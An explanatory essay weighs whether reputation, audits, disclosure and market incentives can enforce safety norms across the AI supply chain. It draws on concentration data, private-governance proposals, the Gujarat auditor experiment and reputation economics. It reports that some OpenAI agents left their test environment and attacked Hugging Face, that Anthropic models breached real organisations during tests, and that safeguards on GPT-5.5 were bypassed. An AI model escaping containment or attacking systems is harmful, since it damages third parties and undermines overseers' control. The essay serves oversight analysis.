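# Whether reputation and market incentives can sustain shared safety norms across AI supply chains

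## The AI supply chain and the case for governing it privately

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply chips, computing, data, models and applications to one another. No company makes a chatbot or a coding assistant from start to finish. One firm designs the processors and another manufactures them. Others run data centres, collect training data, train the model or build the product that people use. "Upstream" means nearer to the suppliers of inputs such as chips, and "downstream" means nearer to the final user.

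Many firms in the AI supply chain have a chance to prevent harm. For example, a chip maker can turn away a buyer, and a model developer can test a model before selling it. Governments regulate some of this conduct. But some scholars, companies and officials argue that firms can hold one another to common safety rules through reputation, contracts, audits, insurance and industry associations, with little or no regulation. How plausible this is depends partly on what each firm sells and to whom.

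### From the chip to the user

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs the processors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Blackwell processors also run a faster version of the finished model, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Nvidia owns no chip factories, so TSMC of Taiwan manufactures its designs, using lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML could therefore refuse to supply machines, TSMC could refuse production capacity, and Nvidia could refuse to supply chips. But chips keep working after delivery, so Nvidia's leverage over an existing customer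 comes mostly from its ability to refuse future orders.

Computing is different, because the customer needs it continuously. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the model trained for 90 to 120 days at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. The article estimates the operating cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per processor-hour. A computing provider could decline such a job or, if its contract allowed, stop it partway through. Cloud companies also sell the finished model. Amazon sells Astra through Bedrock, and Microsoft sells it through a limited-access programme on Azure. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced the Azure programme in *GPT-6 Astra* on the day the rollout began. Either company could refuse to carry a model or to admit a particular customer.

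Model developers also get data from outside suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI has relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data, and that it licenses content from the discussion site Reddit. The paper adds that press reports value the Reddit deal at around $70 million and expect it to lapse in 2027, so Reddit could then choose not to renew it.

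OpenAI itself can refuse access to its models. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its contract to supply models for Anysphere's coding assistant, Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date. It says that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Shah and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, add that the contract gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of control. A developer keeps this power only while it runs the model on computers that it controls or rents. If it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it cannot shut off the downloaded copies.

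At the end of the chain, an application maker can close a user's account, and a user can stop paying. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that large business customers can exert real influence over model and infrastructure providers, whereas individuals mostly have influence in aggregate and see little of what happens upstream. They add that an application built around one model's quirks is costly to move to another. This makes a supplier's threat to cut off access stronger than the number of rival suppliers would suggest, and a customer's threat to leave weaker.

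### How concentrated the chain is

The power to refuse matters most at a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that each can set conditions for those who depend on it. Cen and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to locate such stages from public records. They treat the chain as a graph of organisations linked by documented relationships. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched Google for partnerships, deals, investments and similar events, month by month from November 2022. A language model then read each page twice and extracted pairs of organisations, the type of relationship between them and its direction. The resulting graph draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, and 45 matched the source on every field tested. One had the wrong status, and they could not check the other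 four.

The concentration figures measure how unequally ties between companies are distributed. They include only established ties, each counted once per month for each pair of firms, type of relationship and direction.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Gini coefficient | Equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 51.0 |
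| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.780 | 83.1 |
| Provision of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.831 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 27.6 |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where every company has the same number of ties, to 1, where one company has them all. The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each firm's squared share, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The reciprocal of that sum is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. Computing and hardware come out as the most concentrated part of the chain. They include 740 companies, but the ties are as concentrated as if about 18 equal firms held them all.

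Cen and colleagues warn that these numbers count relationships, not market strength, and they expect that weights based on revenue would show still higher concentration. A pair of firms also gains weight each month the press writes about it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have an investment tie in 48 separate months. The search began with model providers, and its 36 starting names included Nvidia but not TSMC or ASML, so the study covers the far upstream end of the chain only where coverage of other firms mentions it. The table is good evidence that a few companies are central to most documented dealings. It is much weaker evidence about how many alternatives a given buyer has, and the effect of a refusal to sell depends on those alternatives.

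Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their measures are mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have drifted upward since late 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized equivalents, which taken alone would mean less concentration. All three can rise at once if the group of well-connected firms grows while many barely connected newcomers join. This is probably what is happening, with the well-connected group growing slowly and the number of barely connected firms growing fast.

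### Norms, reputations and contracts

A safety norm is a shared rule of conduct meant to prevent harm, such as testing a model before release or refusing to serve a class of customer. If one company tests its models but nobody expects others to do so, testing is that company's policy rather than a shared norm, and a rival that skips the tests has not committed a breach. A firm commits a breach when it violates a norm that it has accepted or that others expect it to follow.

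A firm's reputation is what others believe about how it will behave, based largely on what they know of its past. It disciplines the firm to the extent that those beliefs change who will deal with it and on what terms. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but courts can enforce it, so even private governance by contract depends partly on the state.

The Cursor case involves all of these. The terms of service are the contract, and refusing to supply is the sanction. The reputation is the belief that Musk's companies break contracts, and it extended to Cursor through its owner. OpenAI's stated reason was the past conduct of Musk's companies, not anything Cursor had done. The case also shows why outsiders find private enforcement hard to judge. SpaceX had acquired xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, in February 2026. A company that cuts off a rival's subsidiary may be upholding its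 rules, hurting a competitor, or both, and its public explanation would be much the same in each case.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has written some of the fullest arguments for private governance. His *On Private Governance*, published in Hyperdimensional, defines governing as setting rules for how people use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes and holding violators to account. Private governance is any of this work done outside formal governments. Ball insists that the term covers more than governance by the industry alone. A standards body with academics and consumer groups on its board is also private, and several such bodies could compete.

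### Strong and weak versions of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that private incentives are enough, because customers, insurers, investors and business partners would punish unsafe conduct so reliably that safety law would add nothing. Scholars who favour private governance, including Ball, tend not to go this far. The closest political position is the US administration's call for AI firms to police themselves, which led to the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. One can support self-policing without believing that incentives are enough, but without other rules it depends mostly on them.

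A weaker form of the argument holds that markets complement law. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) defend this version in *AI Governance through Markets* and explicitly do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They describe four mechanisms, each with a case from another field.

*Insurance* puts a price on risk. An insurer charges riskier clients more, demands precautions before offering cover, or excludes certain losses. When premiums on American commercial property rose with the risk of natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and accepted higher deductibles to reduce their costs.

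*Auditing* lets an outsider verify what a firm claims about itself. Zoom came under scrutiny for weak encryption when use of its video-calling service surged during the COVID-19 pandemic. It hired two security firms to examine its systems and later introduced end-to-end encryption.

*Procurement* lets a buyer set standards that suppliers must meet to win its orders. Tomei and colleagues cite NASA's requirements for its Apollo contractors and the purchasing rules of Walmart and Apple, which cover their suppliers' labour conditions and environmental practices.

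*Due diligence* is the examination investors carry out before they commit money. An example is BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and erased 55% of its market value. Tomei and colleagues credit investor pressure with the fuller disclosure and better safety governance that followed.

These cases support the complementary version better than the strong one. The property owners and Zoom did respond to private pressure, but NASA is a government agency spending public money. Much of BP's bill came through the law, so investors who marked down its shares presumably did so partly because they expected courts and regulators to make the company pay. Without that legal liability, it is unclear how much would have been left for anyone doing due diligence to react to.

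A formula that Tomei and colleagues use to describe investment under risk makes the same difficulty visible. The risk-adjusted value of a project is

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return may vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has an expected return of 100, a variation of 40 and a λ of 0.5. Its value is 100 − 20 = 80. Safety work that costs 5 and halves the variation raises the value to 95 − 10 = 85, so a self-interested firm pays for it. Now suppose that the accident which the safety work prevents would fall entirely on third parties, people who are neither buyers nor sellers of the product, and that nobody can make the firm compensate them. The firm's own variation stays at 40, the value drops to 95 − 20 = 75, and the firm skips the work. Tomei and colleagues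 acknowledge the gap: E(X) is a private return and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it.

A related problem is that insurers, buyers and investors all need reliable information about AI systems, but developers hold most of it. Tomei and colleagues propose disclosing standard measures that outsiders can compare, such as the source of training data or the results of adversarial tests. In their model, ignorance can shift λ either way, because investors who know little may become too timid or too bold. λ tends to be low in periods of hype, which would mean that market discipline is weakest when money flows into AI fastest.

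Ball goes further towards the private side, arguing in *On Private Governance* that America should, for now, rely on private governance at least as much as on laws and regulations. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, so the first rules will probably be wrong and need frequent revision. Governments are slow to revise rules, and Ball thinks they should be, because they can seize property and imprison people. Private bodies lack those powers, so they can experiment more freely. He admits that this means trusting the AI field with a great deal of power, but he considers the risk worth taking and asks for transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies. The argument is persuasive where a mistaken rule does limited damage before anyone corrects it. It has less force where the harm is irreversible, because experimenting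 with rules only works if people can recover from the mistakes.

The form of private governance that relies most on the state has private bodies working under public licence. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, argues that companies have technical knowledge of AI that governments lack, but only governments have a democratic mandate to decide which risks the public should bear. Hadfield and Freedman read history as favouring a division of labour. Private organisations ran technical coordination well, from American railway time zones to internet protocols. But the body that supervises American stockbrokers does so under a federal regulator, and the one that manages internet names began under delegation from the US government. Left alone, a self-regulating industry has little except reputation to enforce its rules, and it may weaken political support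 for binding law by looking accountable. Hadfield and Freedman therefore want government to set the outcomes and license competing private verifiers, who would test developers' systems and could lose their licences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme, in which certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

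### What the claim needs

Private incentives can sustain a norm only if firms agree on it, someone who can react learns of breaches, and a firm loses more from a breach than it gains. In the strong version, firms and their business partners must meet all three conditions themselves, while the weaker versions let public authority help.

A handful of upstream companies could agree on a rule far more easily than thousands of application makers could, but those few companies are divided into groups. When Cen and colleagues clustered organisations by the neighbours they share, the clusters partly followed geopolitical lines, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei in one and OpenAI and Microsoft in another. More than half of all ties still cross between clusters, so firms on different sides do deal with one another, though they might not accept the same rule.

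Firms may not learn of breaches elsewhere in the supply chain because they can see their own contractual partners but little beyond them. Cen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh, describe this limit as an "accountability horizon". For example, Nvidia knows who bought its chips, but it may not know what a company several steps down the supply chain does with a model trained on them.

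The firms best placed to punish a safety breach often have a financial stake in the firm they would punish. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, and OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could in principle refuse to serve OpenAI over a safety breach, but doing so would turn away one of its largest customers and damage its own investment.

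## Audits, disclosure and public scoring

A business partner can punish only the breaches it learns of, and the developer holds most of the evidence, such as training records, test results and logs of what a model did. A breach can become known in five ways, which differ in who holds the evidence and who bears the burden of releasing it.

| How the breach becomes known | Who holds the evidence | Who bears the cost of release |
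|---|---|---|
| The firm discloses it | The firm | The firm, through lost business, lawsuits or official attention |
| A victim reports it | The victim, who can often show the harm but not its cause | The victim, who may have to admit a weakness of its own |
| An external auditor finds it | The firm, which usually decides what the auditor sees | Usually the firm, as the auditor's client |
| A public scorecard exposes it | The firm, since scorers rely on its documents and answers | The scorer, often a university or nonprofit |
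| An employee reports it | The employee, though seldom all of it | The employee, who may lose a job and shares |

### What firms and their staff reveal

Firms sometimes have good reason to publish bad news about themselves. Suppose buyers know that every developer has run a certain safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If none of them publishes, buyers assume an average score of 50, so any developer that scored above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen without a regulator, but only if buyers know that the test took place and can trust the published scores.

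Outside testers' findings on AI models are not reliably published, and those that are published can be hard to trust. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists four outside testers: the American and British governments' AI safety institutes; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do; and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI promises there to report their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves it to decide what is relevant. In April 2026 the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, took six hours of expert work to find a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that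 everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

Employees may know about a breach long before outsiders do, but reporting it is a personal risk. OpenAI once had clauses that let it revoke stock options and required employees to stay silent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had removed them in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Dismissal remains a risk. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an investigation by METR, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the firings could discourage others from talking to evaluators, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

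Courts can bring out some of what firms and their staff do not volunteer. Zico Kolter of OpenAI's safety and security committee testified in a trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, welcomes this disclosure but notes that details of when and why the committee made the requests are still missing.

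### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

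Hugging Face could document the intrusion, but OpenAI presumably held the records linking it to the exercise. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders might have taken much longer to identify the source, or failed to. Once Hugging Face had gone public, though, silence would have been risky for OpenAI, because somebody else might have traced the attack and OpenAI would then have had to explain its silence as well as the breach.

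Disclosure by victims works best when the harm is conspicuous and the victim has the staff to investigate it. A person misled by a chatbot may never learn that the developer skipped a test that would have caught the fault. If a developer skips the test and nothing goes wrong, it has still broken the norm, but there is no victim to complain.

Outside reports followed on 26 August. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had investigated on OpenAI's premises. They initially had two days there, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the output of these analysis agents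 was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team still established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which Hugging Face probably could not have worked out from its own records.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove this, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which a victim's public statement or an invited auditor cannot do.

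### What makes auditors report violations

An external auditor checks whether a firm's safety controls exist and work. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports violations may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on the experiment, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

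Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, subject to several safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At the average fee, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

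The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose plants at random for a new system, which 233 of them entered, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
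- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, with 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

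The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which leaves roughly 5% of readings falsely reported. Some distortion remained, as auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the results do not simply reflect more honest firms joining it.

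About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping readings at the 99th percentile shrinks the overall drop to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

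The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut pollution the most, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, and it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Plants well over the limit therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. For the strong version of the private-governance claim to hold, customers or business partners would have to supply the threat that the regulator supplied in Gujarat.

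The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, re-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win their next job by being known as lenient.

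Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team was all male or had less training or experience. These are correlations, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. But the result on payment agrees with the findings from Gujarat, and a brand that fears a scandal can act on it without a regulator by commissioning its own audits.

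The equivalent in AI would be a cloud company or a large customer paying for an audit of a model developer. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that no evaluator can currently do such an audit and give the buyer findings it is entitled to rely on. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, also acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. An AI audit is also harder to re-check than a chimney emissions reading, because a second team would need the same access to confidential systems as the first, and evaluators do not yet agree on what to measure.

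Public licensing of auditors, which Hadfield, Freedman and Ball favour, would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers under most such proposals. It recommends mandatory liability insurance instead.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Before November 2026, OpenAI tightly controlled what METR examined and published. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, for dangerous purposes. It made 17 recommendations, but the scope was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published text. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve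 that report too. METR stated these conditions at the top of both reports, so readers could at least take them into account.

On 12 September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Later that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which calls for an external auditor but, as the National Law Review notes, sets no standard of independence and does not require publication. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators.

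| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training and help to correct faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment was still under discussion |
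| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |

These terms allow much more than a test shortly before release. Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). METR may decide for itself what to investigate within the chosen training run. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates.

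Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". It partly repairs the weakness in voluntary disclosure, because readers learn that OpenAI held something back even if they do not learn what it was, but they still cannot check the conclusion themselves.

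OpenAI provides tools and computing for at least some of these assessments. Under its earlier programme of outside testing, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators received funding or subsidised computing whether or not their results were favourable, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. If the same terms apply now, they solve only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found. A flat fee removes the reward for a particular result, but an evaluator may still hope that the client will hire it again. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work.

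OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods, but it is unclear who can end the agreements early. The right to end them early may matter little in practice, since the engagements are short and OpenAI can drop an evaluator by not inviting it back.

Unlike the system in Gujarat, OpenAI's lacks random assignment, payment from an independent fund and routine re-checks by a second team. But the comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators. The Gujarat auditors competed largely on price and could build a business on leniency, whereas Apollo and METR depend on a reputation for candour with researchers and the public, and have openly criticised their access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying the limits were too narrow for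 a credible embedded assessment, and that its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the task as covering one part of one model's training. It also reports Transluce's statement that its access fell short of an employee's. An auditor that says such things about a client while working for it is not selling leniency. Reputation seems to have made the evaluators franker, but it has not given them more access.

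A more serious limitation is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The evaluators may discover that a model misbehaves, or that a safeguard would fail to catch it, but they are less likely to discover that OpenAI skipped a test it had promised to run. A shared norm depends on someone noticing this kind of breach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the condition that findings influence decisions about development. Transluce hopes to examine part of this in early 2027 by studying how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

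### When the evaluator is at fault

Outside testers can also cause incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to the same contractor, Irregular, which tests the security of frontier models.

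Competing developers had come to depend on one testing firm, Irregular, so a fault in its work could affect all of them. This is a drawback of having so few qualified evaluators. A client that loses confidence in one may also struggle to replace it, which weakens any threat to leave. It is unclear whether any of Irregular's clients changed the terms on which they hire it.

A shared contractor also makes it harder to assign blame. The developer supplied the model and the contractor set up the test, so each can blame the other, and an outsider without the contract or the logs has little basis for deciding who is at fault. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges routinely checked the auditors' work. AI developers could similarly pay a second firm to inspect a test environment before the test begins. This would be easier than repeating a whole evaluation because the inspector would not need access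 to the model.

### What public scorecards can measure

Public scorecards compare firms using information that is already available or that the firms agree to supply. Universities and nonprofits run many of them, so the scorer does not depend on the firm for its fee, though it still depends on the firm for information. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers about their safety practices, one said that it had used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred not to name them. OpenAI listed the American and British safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Readers can look up what OpenAI's testers published, but they cannot do this when a firm withholds its evaluators' names.

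The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers one point for each of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI received a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it, but none for its largest public datasets, which it did not disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so its average is not directly comparable with earlier ones, but the researchers still concluded that transparency had deteriorated.

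The index measures openness, not safety, so a developer could gain points by publishing a full account of its own reckless conduct. But the scores are a direct test of whether public comparison pushes firms to disclose more, and the results are discouraging. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these firms want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. If so, a scorecard can discourage the most obvious secrecy while leaving firms free to withhold the information that would damage them most.

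## When the loss of customers deters a breach

Customers can punish a firm by leaving once a breach is public, but this threat deters the firm only if it expects to lose more from their leaving than it gains from the breach. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when this condition holds for goods whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay. A business that buys access to an AI model is in a similar position, because it can try the model but cannot see whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

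### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm can gain an amount g, once, by breaking a norm. For example, it might skip a safety test and release a model earlier. With probability q, the breach becomes known. Customers then leave for good, and the firm loses a yearly profit of L from the next year onwards. A dollar of next year's profit is worth δ dollars to the firm today, where δ is between 0 and 1. A dollar the year after that is worth δ², and so on. The lost profits are therefore worth

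L × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = L × δ/(1−δ)

today. The firm loses them only if the breach comes out, so it keeps the norm if

g ≤ q × L × δ/(1−δ)

The right-hand side is the deterrent. The table shows its value for a breach that gains $50 million and puts $20 million of yearly profit at risk.

| Weight on next year's profit (δ) | Chance of exposure (q) | Deterrent ($ million) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
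| 0.9 | 0.2 | 36 | Commits the breach |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 | Keeps the norm |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 23 | Commits the breach |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 47 | Commits the breach |

When δ is 0.9, the firm keeps the norm as long as the chance of exposure is at least 28%. Better audits could plausibly raise the chance to that level. When δ is 0.7, no audit can deter the breach, because it is profitable even if the firm is certain that customers will find out.

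The condition also assumes that customers never come back. If they return after three years, the deterrent in the second row of the table drops from $90 million to about $24 million, and the firm commits the breach.

### Why the firm needs a profit to lose

The best-known version of this argument is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They assume that no court will enforce a promise about quality and that managers care only about money. They also assume the best case for reputation, in which customers share information at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and none buys from it again. In the notation above, q is 1.

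Klein and Leffler show that firms in a perfectly competitive market always cheat, even if cheating drives their customers away. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm makes no profit beyond its costs and loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot verify, so they avoid being cheated but cannot buy the better product.

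The solution is a price above cost. Let H be an honest firm's profit in each period, C the profit in the single period when it cheats, and r the interest rate. Honesty is worth H/r today and cheating is worth C/(1+r), so honesty pays if

C/H < (1+r)/r

If L stands for H, and g for the extra profit C − H, this becomes g < L/r. This is the earlier condition with q = 1 and δ = 1/(1+r), except when the two sides are equal.

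A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheating firm receives that price too and will want to sell as much as possible before customers find out. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price still makes honesty more profitable unless the cheating firm can expand its output by a very large amount. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to be more than 20 times what the firm would sell if it were honest.

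Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) reaches a similar result and explains the extra profit. A firm has to invest in a reputation before buyers will trust it, and the higher price repays that investment. His earlier paper, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), is less optimistic. It shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. The delay could matter a lot in AI, where developers replace their models often. By the time customers learn that a developer skimped on testing one model, they may already be using the next.

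These results imply that reputation does little to deter an application maker with dozens of close rivals and almost no profit margin. A firm at a chokepoint earns more, but its customers may have no other supplier, so it can keep most of its profit after a breach. Losing customers is a serious threat only to a firm that profits from them and whose customers can switch to a rival. Large model developers may meet these conditions better than most firms in the AI supply chain, though switching costs make their customers slower to leave.

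The deterrent also depends on what the firm has spent its money on. Klein and Leffler distinguish assets that a firm could sell or use elsewhere from those, such as advertising, that are worthless outside its own business. A firm that has spent heavily on its brand loses that investment if customers leave, so the spending gives buyers some reason to trust the firm. By the same logic, a developer's brand adds more to the deterrent than its processors do, because the developer could sell the processors or rent them out.

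Finally, buyers have to know which firm to blame. If they cannot tell who supplied a bad product, they lose trust in the whole industry, and the firm at fault bears only part of the loss. This could happen in AI, because the user of an application may not know which company's model it runs on.

### Races and very large harms

The weight δ depends on the interest rate r and on the probability s that the firm will have the same business next year, with δ = s/(1+r). At an interest rate of 5%, a firm with a 94.5% chance of keeping its business has a δ of 0.9. A firm with a 73.5% chance has a δ of 0.7, which was low enough in the table for the breach to be profitable even if it was certain to be exposed.

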